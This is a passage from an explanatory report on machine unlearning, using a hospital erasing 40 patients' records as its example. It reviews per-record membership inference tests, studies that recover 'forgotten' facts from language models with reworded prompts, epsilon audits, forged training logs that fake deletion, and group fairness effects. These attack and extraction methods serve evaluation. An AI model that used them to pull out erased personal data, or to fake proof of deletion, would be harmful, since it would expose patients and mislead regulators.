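4. It sets aside half the models of each kind. For each patient, it fits one normal curve to the scores of the remaining retrained models on her record and another to the scores of the remaining unlearned models. The scores are the same as in LiRA.
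5. For each of the 100 models set aside, it guesses from the two curves whether the model is retrained or unlearned, separately for each patient.
6. It reports the share of correct guesses for the worst-protected patients as well as the average over all 40.

If the removal worked perfectly, the guesses for every patient would be right about half the time. With 100 guesses per patient, the highest of 40 results would usually be around 61% by chance, so the hospital should retest the patients with the highest results on fresh models. It should also check the scores, because Hayes and colleagues warn that a removal method can distort them so much that a normal curve fits badly, which weakens the attack.

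The test takes 200 training runs. A hospital that can afford them can also afford to retrain once instead of using the heuristic, so the test makes sense mainly for a method that will handle many requests, or for judging a supplier's claim. If the model is too large to train 200 times, the hospital can test the method on a smaller model, but the result may not hold for the larger one.

The hospital also needs a copy of the forgotten records so that it can score them. It can run the test before deleting them from its files, or use records of fictitious patients that it added to the training data beforehand.

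### What an average hides

Many tests pool the forgotten records, which can hide failures on individual records. Suppose retrained models have a mean score of 2 on each of 40 forgotten patients, with a standard deviation of 1. The unlearned model scores 4 on the 20 patients it still remembers and 0 on the other 20. Its average is also 2, so comparing averages does not reveal that its score for every patient is two standard deviations from the retrained mean.

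Hayes and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used each removal method to make each classifier forget 40 different random sets of 200 pictures. They compared their per-record attack with the best pooled attack they could find, which learns one rule for all records. Before any removal, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time. After removal with the two strongest heuristic methods, the per-record attack was right more than 70% of the time and the pooled attack less than 60%. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order. A pooled test, which takes less computation, may therefore be good enough for choosing between two suppliers, but it doesn't show how well either supplier protects a patient.

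With every method, some of the forgotten pictures were easier to identify after the removal than before it. The attack's success also varied between models that differed only in the order of the training data. It usually identified one picture with confidence, but it was wrong about that picture for 10 of the 100 models that had removed it. A supplier who tests only one model may therefore get a favourable result by chance.

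The choice of records matters too. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, point out that most evaluations remove random records, most of which were never very exposed. They attacked vulnerable records instead. When the removal method worked by raising the model's error on the forget set, their attack identified at least 20% of the forgotten pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. It identified up to 54% of chosen seven-word sequences in a language model. If the supplier demonstrated its method on 40 random patients, about 39 would be from group A, and the result would reveal little about the 40 who left.

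They also criticise tests that compare only the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models. Each model could be right about 30 of the 40 patients, but not the same 30.

A proof can also bound only the average error. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, fit simple statistical models to the data with and without the forget set, and use the difference to correct the original model's outputs. Under certain conditions, they can bound how far the result is from an ideal retrained model, but they note that the bound is an average over inputs and doesn't protect each example. Suppose the distance is 2.5 for each of the 40 patients in the forget set and 0 for everyone else. The average over 10,000 patients is then 0.01, which is 250 times smaller than the distance for each patient in the forget set.

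### Forgetting too much

If the model now gets all 40 patients wrong, its errors can reveal that they asked for their records to be deleted, though a supplier may present this result as a success. If retrained models give a patient's actual outcome a probability of about 88% and the unlearned model gives it 5%, the unlearned model's score is −3, while the retrained models' scores average 2. A model that had never seen her record would not be so wrong about her. An attack that looks only for unusually low losses would classify her as a non-member, but anyone with a few reference models could tell from the unusually high loss that she had asked for deletion.

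Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which were random strings, invented private facts such as a person's salary, and absurd answers to simple questions. They then tried to remove one kind of planted example at a time by training the model further on the other data. For the random strings, a membership inference attack became less accurate over the first two passes through that data, then improved again, and by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before the removal. For the private facts and the absurd answers, its accuracy never fell below 80%.

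Stopping at the right moment is difficult because a model forgets records at different speeds. The researchers tried excluding each random string from further removal once the model gave it a lower probability than models that had never seen it did. The probability of many of these strings kept falling anyway, likely because the model was learning to give any random string a low probability. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

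### Slightly altered records

An unlearning method may suppress a record exactly as it stands but miss nearly identical versions. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term residual knowledge for cases where the unlearned model still recognises a slightly altered copy of a forgotten record and a retrained model does not. In the hospital's case, the model might fail to predict the patient's outcome from her exact record but get it right if someone changes her age from 62 to 63. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge after very small changes. Two retrained models would also disagree about some altered pictures, so the hospital should count only what exceeds the usual disagreement between retrained models.

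Hsu and colleagues call such disagreement inevitable, even for a method with a certificate, but their proof gives little reason to distrust a strong certificate. As they acknowledge, the certificate also covers predictions on altered records, because of the post-processing property. Their result concerns particular pairs of models and assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. At an unlearning epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, it guarantees such disagreement with a probability of only about 0.003%.

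Heuristic methods have no such bound, so the hospital should also score a few altered versions of each forgotten record. Hsu and colleagues propose further training that penalises the model for recognising altered copies. The hospital would have to check that this training doesn't make the model recognise fewer copies than a retrained model would, because retrained models may recognise some of them.

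### Language models that still answer

For a language model, the equivalent of an altered record is a reworded question. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then used several methods to remove the 40 pairs about two of those authors.

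The researchers first measured Forget Quality, a standard score that compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that never trained on them, where 1 is the best score. They then had another language model rewrite each question in eight styles, such as role-play or an unfinished passage, and revise the attempts that failed. A third model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response contained, and the researchers counted any rating above 0.2 as a leak.

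| Method | How it works | Forget Quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Penalises the forgotten answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternatives | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal representations | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | | 87.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 320 responses for each method. Multiple-choice questions had the lowest leak rates, between 45% and 70%. Two other methods changed only the prompt, not the model's parameters. The researchers didn't attack them because their Forget Quality fell almost to zero when they had to forget 20 authors.

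Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) presents the study as evidence of a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The gap is real, since some responses repeated whole sentences about the invented authors word for word. But its size is uncertain, because the study reports no leak rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. Such a model could have produced some of the "leaks" by guessing. The study's main example is the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti, and the answer, Kuwait City, can be guessed from the name. The automatic rating was also wrong about three of the ten responses that one of the researchers checked by hand. It counted two false answers as leaks, including one that called a florist an architect, and missed one true answer.

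Forget Quality compares the two models over all the questions together. With only 40 questions, a high score may mean that there was too little data to detect a difference.

The researchers also asked the 40 questions plainly in seven other languages, and 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. This figure isn't comparable with the others because it is based on how much a response's wording overlaps with the reference answer. No responses in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as leaks, perhaps partly because a correct answer in another script shares few words with an English reference.

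A hospital that has removed a patient's letters from a language model should ask the same reworded questions of that model and of several models retrained without the letters. If the unlearned model reveals her details in 75% of responses and the retrained models do so in 20%, incomplete removal accounts for at most the 55-point difference. The other 20 points come from guesswork or other people's letters.

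### Measuring the unlearning epsilon

These tests show whether a method failed, but not how the failure compares with a promised unlearning epsilon. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, which Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, Anastasia Koloskova and Sanmi Koyejo published in July 2026, converts an attack's success into a lower bound on the unlearning epsilon, much as audits of DP training do for the training epsilon.

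1. The auditor picks a pool of records, a tenth of the data in the image experiments, and divides it into batches.
2. In each run, the auditor draws half of the batches at random and trains a model on them and the retain set. The removal method then removes these batches. The other half of the pool has never been in the training data.
3. From the unlearned model alone, the auditor guesses which batches it has forgotten and which it never saw. The guesses rely on 50 earlier practice runs, from which the auditor has learned how forgotten and unseen records usually score. The auditor may abstain on uncertain batches.
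4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and repeats the whole experiment 10 to 100 times.
5. The auditor calculates the smallest unlearning epsilon that could plausibly explain the average count, with a 5% risk of error.

The last step works because of a limit on how good the guesses can be. With an unlearning epsilon of ε, and a delta of 0, the probability of any model after removal is within a factor of e^ε of its probability under the reference. The probabilities after two different removals can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three, and the auditor's chance of naming the right three is at most

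e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

An auditor can be right at most 5% of the time if epsilon is 0, 28% if it is 1 and 96% if it is 3. An auditor who is right much more often than 28% of the time can therefore reject a claim that epsilon is 1.

The researchers tested methods on CIFAR-100 images and on a small language model trained on lines from Shakespeare's plays. The image column shows results for randomly chosen forget sets.

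| Method | Proof | Bound, pictures | Bound, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | about 0 | not tested |
| Further training on the retain set | None | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Raising the error on the forget set, then further training | None | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Newton-type update with noise | Only for bowl-shaped losses | 142.5 | 4.2 |

*Rewind-to-Delete*, which also has a proof, got very small bounds as well. The Newton-type update comes with a certificate but had the worst result on images, because the certificate assumes a loss shape that neural networks don't have. A hospital that relied on the certificate without checking this assumption would be worse off than one that knew it was using a heuristic.

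By the audit's formula, a bound of 81.5 corresponds to about 66% correct guesses on 3,000 pictures, where chance gives 50%. The bound is so high because it covers removing 2,250 pictures at once, and thousands of guesses, each slightly better than chance, add up to overwhelming evidence. It rules out any useful guarantee for the whole group. But for a single picture, 66% is compatible with an epsilon below 1, so the hospital shouldn't tell each patient that her own exposure is e^81.5.

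### What a small bound leaves open

The bounds near zero are weaker evidence than the gap in the table suggests. The researchers audited the methods with proofs using six large batches, because the auditor did no better than guessing with smaller ones. Even an auditor who named the right three batches in all 100 runs could show only that epsilon is at least 3.2. The audit of the heuristics used 4,500 single pictures and could show a lower bound of up to about 1,000.

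The researchers also ran model clipping with so little noise that its certified unlearning epsilon was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything meaningful. The audit's lower bound on epsilon was still about 0. Either the method forgets far better than its proof guarantees, or the attack is too weak to detect what remains. The first is plausible because the method's noisy phase destroys most of what the original model learned, but the audit can't distinguish the two. Koloskova and Koyejo also helped develop model clipping, so an audit by someone else would be valuable.

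To see how much an audit can miss, one study audited a model with one parameter and a bowl-shaped loss, examining the parameter directly. With up to 200,000 test models, the audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.39 for a Newton-type update certified at 1, and 2.5 for one certified at 10. Even under these ideal conditions, the audit found less than half of the epsilon that the certificate allowed.

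Certificates usually allow a small positive delta, but the main audit works only for a delta of 0. A large bound therefore doesn't strictly refute a certificate with a positive delta, although it is a strong reason to look for an error. The audit also doesn't check accuracy or closeness to ordinary retraining, so a procedure that sets every parameter to zero would pass.

### Why the weights can't prove it

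All these tests run the removal method many times, because inspecting the parameters of the one model that the hospital uses wouldn't reveal which data produced them. For example, the parameter in the one-parameter model could end up at 10 with or without one of the model's records.

Anvith Thudi and others showed in 2022 that this extends to neural networks, to within a small error. Suppose one training step used a batch of 100 patients that included the woman from group B. Among the other 9,999 patients, there may be another 100 whose average gradient is almost the same. By replacing every batch that contained her with one like this, the hospital could write a training log that leaves her out and ends at nearly the same parameters. The log would look like proof that the model had forgotten her, even though the hospital hadn't changed the model.

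The distance between the parameters of an unlearned model and those of a retrained one is weak evidence of whether the unlearned model has forgotten. Hayes and colleagues note that two networks with very different parameters can compute exactly the same function, for example when they have the same internal units in a different order.

People whose data are in a model have tried to verify deletion themselves by planting records with a hidden mark and testing whether the model still reacts to the mark afterwards. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* cites work showing that a dishonest provider can cheat such checks.

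The hospital can therefore support only a claim about its procedure. It can publish the removal program, the reference and the test results for each record. It must also show that the same program produced the model now in use, and its own log isn't enough to prove this. An outside inspector could watch the program run, or the hospital could run it on protected hardware that accepts only published programs, as Google does for its keyboard models.

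## Checking how forgetting changes accuracy across groups

Even if the hospital can show that its model has forgotten the 40 patients from group B, it doesn't know how accurate the model is for the 160 whose data remains. Doctors use the model to flag patients at high risk of complications, who then get closer monitoring. If the new model misses more complications in group B, the erasure harms patients who never requested it.

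### Ways to measure a gap

Group fairness means similar error or decision rates across groups of people. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 new patients from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 200 | 300 |
| of whom the model flags | 160 | 180 |
| Patients without complications | 800 | 700 |
| of whom the model flags | 80 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 82% |

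Researchers would summarise this table in several ways.

- **Accuracy gap:** the difference in accuracy between the groups, here 6 percentage points.
- **Worst-group accuracy:** the accuracy for the group the model serves worst, here 82%.
- **Demographic parity:** the model should flag the same share of each group. It flags 240 of 1,000 patients in both, so the gap is 0.
- **Equalized odds:** the model should flag the same share of patients with complications in each group, and the same share of those without. It flags 80% and 60% of patients with complications, and 10% and 8.6% of the others. The average of the two differences is 10.7 points.

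The model misses 40% of the complications in group B and 20% in group A, even though it is perfectly fair by demographic parity. Demographic parity is the wrong standard here because group B has more complications, so a good model would flag more of its patients. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests demographic parity for decisions such as hiring and loans, and equalized odds for medical diagnosis. It also compares two ways of fine-tuning a model that classifies faces by gender. The one that takes less compute could look less fair than the other on equalized odds but equally fair on demographic parity. The hospital should therefore choose its measure before it sees any results.

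Many papers on fairness abbreviate demographic parity as "DP", so a column headed "DP" in a supplier's report may not refer to differential privacy.

### Why the guarantees don't cover fairness

Exact unlearning reproduces the retrained reference, including any gaps in accuracy between groups. If models retrained on the 9,960 remaining patients misclassify 12% of group A and 30% of group B on average, exactly unlearned models will have the same average error rates. A certificate limits only the distance from the reference, so the reference's gaps can be any size.

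DP doesn't limit the size of the gap between groups either. A program that ignores the training data has an epsilon of 0, even if it never flags anyone from group B and so misses every complication in that group.

DP does limit how much a gap can change when one person leaves. Suppose models trained with the woman's record misclassify 10% of group B patients on average. Removing her record can raise any given patient's probability of being misclassified by at most a factor of e^ε, plus the small delta, so the same limit holds for the average over all patients. At an epsilon of 1, the expected error without her record is between about 3.7% and 27%. If both groups start at 10%, one could in theory rise to 27% while the other falls to 3.7%, so a gap of zero could grow to more than 23 points. Removing one record in 10,000 will seldom have so large an effect, but the guarantee doesn't rule it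 out.

The limit is useless for 40 removals because, under group privacy, the factor compounds with each person and pushes the limit on the error above 100% by the third removal. A certificate with an unlearning epsilon of 1 for the whole forget set is more useful. If retrained models misclassify 10% of group B, the unlearned models misclassify at most about 27% on average. But retraining may have raised the error from 5% to 10%, and no certificate limits that increase.

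### What 40 requests do to a group of 200

The 40 requests remove 0.4% of the hospital's data but 20% of its data on group B. The standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so for group B it rises by about 12% (√(200/160) ≈ 1.12). If 60 of the 200 patients had complications, the standard error of that 30% rate rises from 3.2 to 3.6 percentage points. For the same rate in group A, it would stay at about 0.5 points.

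Differentially private training also adds noise, which affects small groups more. In a private complication rate, the noise is 49 times larger for a group of 200 people than for one of 9,800, and 61 times larger if deletions shrink the smaller group to 160. If a hospital leaves a differentially private model unchanged after the deletions, the model's accuracy for the smaller group stays the same until the hospital next retrains it, and then falls.

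The damage is greater if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Patients who had complications may trust the hospital less. If 30 of the 40 who leave had complications, the rate among the remaining 160 falls from 30% to 19%, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk in group B. This error is about three times the standard error, and it would remain even if the group were much larger.

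Deletion requests are unlikely to be random. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite one study in which wealthier and better educated people were more likely to ask for deletion, and another in which 44.4% of requests about news websites concerned crime or professional wrongdoing. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make a model worse for a group, giving more of its members a reason to leave.

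### Private training and small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without DP, the network recognised 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

To find the cause, they switched off parts of DP-SGD. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient early in training had a length of about 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore shrinks the gradients of the 8s much more. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, and adding noise lowered it to 77%. A batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s, so their clipped gradients were hard to distinguish from noise strong enough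 to hide any single picture. The hospital's batches of 100 would contain about two patients from group B.

The researchers saw the same pattern with faces, tweets and animal photographs, though some of this evidence is weaker. For gender classification, they trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and DP reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned ones. Their test set of 5,000 faces had the same proportions, so it contained only about 83 darker-skinned faces. To speed up private training on tweets, they marked 90% of the posts with an emoji that revealed the correct label.

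Group size is not the only factor in how much accuracy a group loses. In the animal data, reptiles were relatively rare, but the network did well on them with and without DP. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a test in which DP-SGD cut accuracy by 68 points on an underrepresented class and 7 points on the others. On two tabular datasets about people, however, the minority did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the disparity also depends on the type of model, the DP method and how complex each group's data are. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that PATE, which combines the predictions of many models trained on separate parts of the data through a noisy vote, caused smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy.

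Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) prove a more reassuring result in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*.

1. A model classifies a patient correctly by some margin, which is the score of the right category minus the highest score of any other. A small change in the parameters can't alter the prediction unless it uses up this margin.
2. If a model has large margins for most people in a group, two models with similar parameters therefore have similar accuracy for that group, and similar gaps between groups.
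3. The distance between the private and non-private parameters shrinks in proportion to √*p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of records. The difference in fairness shrinks at the same rate.

For logistic regression at an epsilon of 1, the calculated bound is that DP changes the accuracy gap by at most 9.75 points, with 99% probability, when the model is trained on 182,339 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With about 1.5 million census records, the limit is 0.26 points. These figures are averages over two groups, so the limit for the smaller group may be higher.

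The two papers don't contradict each other. The digit network had 431,000 parameters and was trained on 54,649 pictures, so √*p*/*n* was about 350 times larger than in the CelebA test. The proof also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which a neural network doesn't have. Mangold and colleagues found that their bounds become meaningful at about 100,000 records. If the CelebA bound grew in inverse proportion to the number of records, it would reach about 178 points for the hospital's 10,000 patients, which rules nothing out. In their experiments, though, private models stayed much closer to the non-private one than the bound required, so the hospital may see only a small change, but it has to measure this. Mangold and colleagues stress that they bound only the difference between the two models, so if the non-private model is unfair, the private one may be just as unfair.

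### Removal and the people who stay

De Min and colleagues tested what happens when most deletion requests come from one group. They used a model that predicts whether a face is labeled attractive in the CelebA dataset. They removed half of the pictures of men labeled attractive, and then either retrained the model or applied one of several heuristic unlearning methods.

| Model | Accuracy for men labelled attractive | Overall accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) |
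|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 82.8% | 20.9 |
| Retrained on the retain set | 56.9% | 82.3% | 31.6 |
| SalUn (heuristic) | 48.8% | 82.4% | 31.6 |
| L1-sparse (heuristic) | 47.5% | 81.3% | 37.5 |
| SCRUB (heuristic) | 42.6% | 79.8% | 40.1 |

The table shows that retraining lowered accuracy by more than ten points for the affected group but by only half a point on average, so a hospital that checked just overall accuracy would have missed the group's loss. With SCRUB, the group lost 24.7 points. Of these, 10.4 came from the missing data, since retraining loses them too, and the other 14.3 came from the method. A supplier is responsible only for the loss from its method, but a hospital that tests just the original and unlearned models can't separate that from the loss due to the missing data.

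The same thing happens in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 fictitious people with balanced attributes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half of them and kept the other half for measuring fairness. When they removed half of the men with right-wing views and retrained, the demographic parity gap on the unseen people grew from 4.25 to 30.42 points, because the model now linked political views with gender. Removing half of the adults with low net worth raised the gap from 4.35 to 17.65 points.

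Some heuristic methods left a smaller gap than retraining because they forgot too little or made the model fail on questions it should still answer. In the test with right-wing men, a method that trains the model to make errors on the forget set left a gap of only 1.24 points, but the model still answered 63% of the questions about the people it was supposed to forget correctly, against 17% for the retrained model. In the test with low net worth, a method that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" reduced the gap to 0.04 points, but the model then answered only 17% of the questions about the people it was supposed to remember, down from 67%.

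Findings on SISA's fairness conflict. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) compared SISA, another unlearning method and full retraining on three data sets, with three patterns of deletion, and found that SISA gave the fairest results. Deleting records uniformly did not necessarily change fairness for any of the methods. In the same year, Koch and Soll concluded that SISA disadvantages minority classes, and Oesterling and colleagues cite this as evidence that SISA and fairness are incompatible. The studies may be measuring different things. A gap between groups can shrink because a method makes predictions worse for everyone, and a minority class is a rare outcome, which is different from a small group of people. At the hospital, each of five shards would have about 32 patients from group B after the removals. Averages over the shards could still be accurate, but five patients with the same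 rare condition would be split among several models, and perhaps none of the models would learn the pattern.

Deletion can do more harm in models that learn from connections between people, such as friendships or money transfers. Liu, Poduval and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing*, found that both exact and approximate methods increased bias in such models. The increase was larger for exact methods, which here split the network into shards, and when the deleted data came from the disadvantaged group. Combining the shards' models could bring bias back even if each model was fair, so the researchers added one fairness term for each shard and another for the combined model.

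Removing data can also narrow a gap between groups. Oesterling and colleagues found that on Adult, a table of census data, models became fairer as ordinary unlearning methods removed the records of people in the minority, perhaps because some of those records were outliers. Cianfarani and Cohen mention a related technique that searches for the training records that contribute most to a model's unfairness.

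Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* that forgetting one group can change the results for others. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, and then made it forget young women. Two of their methods deleted the description for young women from the classifier. Accuracy for old women then rose by 60 to 71 points, depending on the CLIP version and method.

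The change improved accuracy for old women, though the researchers describe it as a shift of bias. In the version of CLIP with the largest rise, the model had previously recognised fewer than 29% of them. Both methods left the classifier unable to label any young women correctly, and one also lowered accuracy for young men by 14 to 26 points. A third method, which edited the picture data instead, lowered accuracy for men of both ages by 28 to 41 points, but CLIP still recognised about two-thirds of the young women. The study removed no training records and had no retrained model for comparison, so it doesn't show what an erasure request would do. Its results are still a good reason to check accuracy for groups that made no requests.

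### Unequal exposure to attacks

Membership inference risk, like accuracy, can differ between groups. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) varied the share of one category in the training data and found that the risk changes when categories are unevenly represented. In a set of face photographs, minority groups were more exposed. *Privacy for All* (2020) introduced a measure of this disparity, the difference in an attack's success between demographic groups, and examined whether DP reduces it.

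Under DP, the same epsilon covers every record, but some records are safer than this limit suggests. The noise hides a record better if its gradients are small, so researchers can calculate a smaller epsilon for it. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) compared these epsilons across groups and found that groups with worse accuracy generally also had worse privacy. In CIFAR-10, the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. The two classes are the same size, so the difference came from how hard the pictures are to classify. In a set of face photographs, the average epsilon was 35% higher for the ethnic group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

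*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that models leaked more about minority groups on every data set it tested. DP reliably reduced the risk but could severely reduce accuracy for the same groups. Some training methods designed to improve fairness reduced the exposure of particular groups, while others shifted it unevenly. Mangold and colleagues cite earlier work in which enforcing fairness increased leakage for the disadvantaged group. A model that has to fit a small group more closely probably also memorizes that group's members better.

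The hospital should expect the 160 patients remaining in group B to be more exposed now that their group is smaller, so it should report LiRA's results for them separately. Group B has too few non-members to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% directly, but the hospital can use the reference models to get more non-member scores. If it trains 256 of them on random halves of the data, each patient is a non-member for about 128. The 160 patients then provide about 20,000 non-member scores, enough to set a threshold for group B alone.

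### Repairs and what they cost

Oesterling and colleagues added a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. For every pair of patients with the same outcome, one from group A and one from group B, they take the difference between the model's scores. They then average these differences and square the result. A setting γ controls how much weight the penalty has against ordinary accuracy.

The penalty complicates certified removal, which normally relies on each record contributing separately to the loss. The penalty pairs each patient with every patient in the other group, so removing one patient from group B eliminates 0.5% of all pairs, and removing one from group A eliminates 0.01%. Oesterling and colleagues rewrote the penalty so that a Newton step can account for the lost pairs, and proved a certified-removal guarantee relative to retraining with the same penalty.

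The unlearning method was tested with logistic regression on data about criminal defendants, incomes and high school students. Its equalized odds gap stayed close to that of fair retraining and was usually smaller than that of methods that ignore fairness. The update was 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining.

Removing people from a small group requires extra noise. The bound on the update's error contains a term proportional to one divided by the square of the group's size, which is about 2,400 times larger for group B than for group A. If the model's parameter vector has length 1, the whole bound is about four times as large for a patient from group B, and the noise grows with the bound. This noise affects predictions for both groups. Fairness also becomes hard to estimate when few people are left in a group. On the Adult dataset, where the minority group is about 10% of the data, results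 became unstable when the researchers removed nearly all of that group.

A fairness term can also make unlearning almost as slow as retraining. In *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, Reddy, S K and colleagues (2026) cluster patients from several hospitals so that the clusters describe two groups of patients comparably well. Each record has a weight of one divided by its group's size, so removing one patient changes the weights of everyone else in that group, including patients at hospitals that received no deletion request. Their method gives exactly the same result as fair retraining. It was 35.8 times as fast as retraining when a whole institution withdrew from the simplest version of the model, but only about 1.06 times as fast when individual people withdrew.

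De Min and colleagues propose a simpler repair, reweighting, which shows the model the remaining members of a depleted group more often. Each group's weight is its number of records before the removal divided by its number after. They define a group as a combination of a characteristic and an outcome, so the hospital would treat group B patients with and without complications separately. If 30 of the 60 patients with complications leave, the remaining 30 get a weight of 2. If 10 of the 140 without complications leave, the remaining 130 get a weight of 1.08. With these weights, the remaining patients again represent a group of 200 with a complication rate of 30%.

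On CelebA, retraining with these weights raised accuracy for the affected men from 56.9% to 67.8%, slightly above the original model, and overall accuracy was 82.4%. On FairFace, another set of face photos, it brought the affected group's accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 71.2% originally. The weights helped much less on Waterbirds, a small set of bird pictures, where the group's accuracy was 56.6% originally, 49.4% after retraining without weights and 51.6% with them. De Min and colleagues think the model overfitted the few remaining pictures. The hospital in this example has only 30 group B patients with complications, so it should expect results closer to those on Waterbirds.

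Reweighting also probably makes the 30 patients easier to identify, because it doubles their influence on the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the privacy calculation for DP-SGD isn't valid for records sampled more often or weighted more heavily in training. A hospital that includes these patients in 2% of batches instead of 1% therefore has to use 2% to calculate their epsilon.

**Separate thresholds.** The hospital can also keep the model unchanged and flag patients from group B at a lower predicted risk. This would catch some of the 120 complications the model missed in the table at the start of this section, but it would also lead to more unnecessary monitoring. A lower threshold can't recover a pattern the model never learned.

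### Whether a repaired model still counts as retrained

A repair changes the training procedure, so the repaired model no longer matches the retrained reference, and a test that compares them may wrongly suggest that the repaired model failed to forget. In the CelebA experiment, the retrained model was right about 54.6% of the forgotten pictures. MIU, an unlearning method that De Min and colleagues designed for this problem, was right about 68.8% when they combined it with reweighting. It appears to remember the pictures when compared with ordinary retraining, but looks close to ideal when compared with retraining that uses the same reweighting, which was right about 66.6%.

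De Min and colleagues chose the second reference. They argue that a model has forgotten a picture if it does about as well on it as on new pictures of the same group. MIU's accuracy on new pictures was 69.0%. They rejected another repair, group-DRO, which puts more weight on whichever group has the largest errors. It raised accuracy for the affected men to 83.5% and cut the equalized odds gap to 3.9 points, but it was also right about 82.8% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 66.6% for the original model. They thought this would make it hard to tell whether an unlearning method had worked. That is a reasonable objection to using group-DRO as a reference, but the high accuracy isn't evidence that the model remembers those pictures, since it never saw them. A hospital could still prefer group-DRO for fairness, although it reduced overall accuracy by 2.9 points and made results for the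 affected group worse on FairFace.

Orsingher and colleagues combine two standards, that a model should forget as well as the retrained model does and that its demographic parity gap should be zero. No actual model meets both, and an average distance from the two standards can hide incomplete forgetting. Their method, FAUN, reduced the gap to 0.18 points in the test with right-wing men but still answered 35% of the questions about the forgotten people, twice the share that the retrained model answered.

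Which information a repair uses matters more than whether it changes the procedure. If the hospital chooses a repair rule that depends only on the retain set and outside sources, it can apply the same rule to the unlearned model and to the retrained reference. Both models have the same retain set, so by post-processing they remain at least as close as before, and the certificate still holds relative to the repaired reference. The hospital can truthfully say that the patients' records did not shape the repair, but not that the model is what its original procedure would have produced.

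Reweighting as De Min and colleagues define it doesn't meet this condition, because the weights depend on how many records each group had before the removal. Suppose only the woman leaves and the hospital publishes its weights. A weight of 60/59 for group B patients with complications would reveal that she had them, and a weight of 140/139 for the others would reveal that she did not. The effect on the model is tiny, but the reference still depends on her record. The hospital can avoid this by taking its target from another source, such as published national complication rates for group B. It should also use a fixed limit, such as a maximum share of missed complications, to decide when to repair the model, because comparing it with the old model would bring the deleted records back into the decision.

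### Checking each group before release

The hospital needs to test the original model, several retrained models and the unlearned model on group B patients whose records none of the models used. If any of the 40 patients who left are in the test data, the hospital has to remove them there too.

The number of test patients limits what these checks can show. With 100 patients from group B and an error rate of 15%, the standard error is 3.6 points, so a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20%, the hospital would need about 900 patients for each model if it tested the models on different patients. Testing both models on the same patients requires fewer, because only the patients on whom the models disagree provide evidence of a difference. If the new model is wrong about 7% of patients whom the old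 one got right, and right about 2% whom the old one got wrong, about 280 patients are enough.

That is still more patients than group B has in the training data. The hospital could collect results from new patients over several years or pool them with other hospitals that treat the same population. Until it has enough results, it should give doctors the error rate for group B with its margin of uncertainty. A test on 100 patients that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the model works as well for group B as before.

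## Meeting the law and wording the claim

The 40 patients from group B have made a legal request, and the hospital has to work out which of its technical results help answer it. It then has to tell the patients what it did, in words a regulator could check.

### The right to erasure

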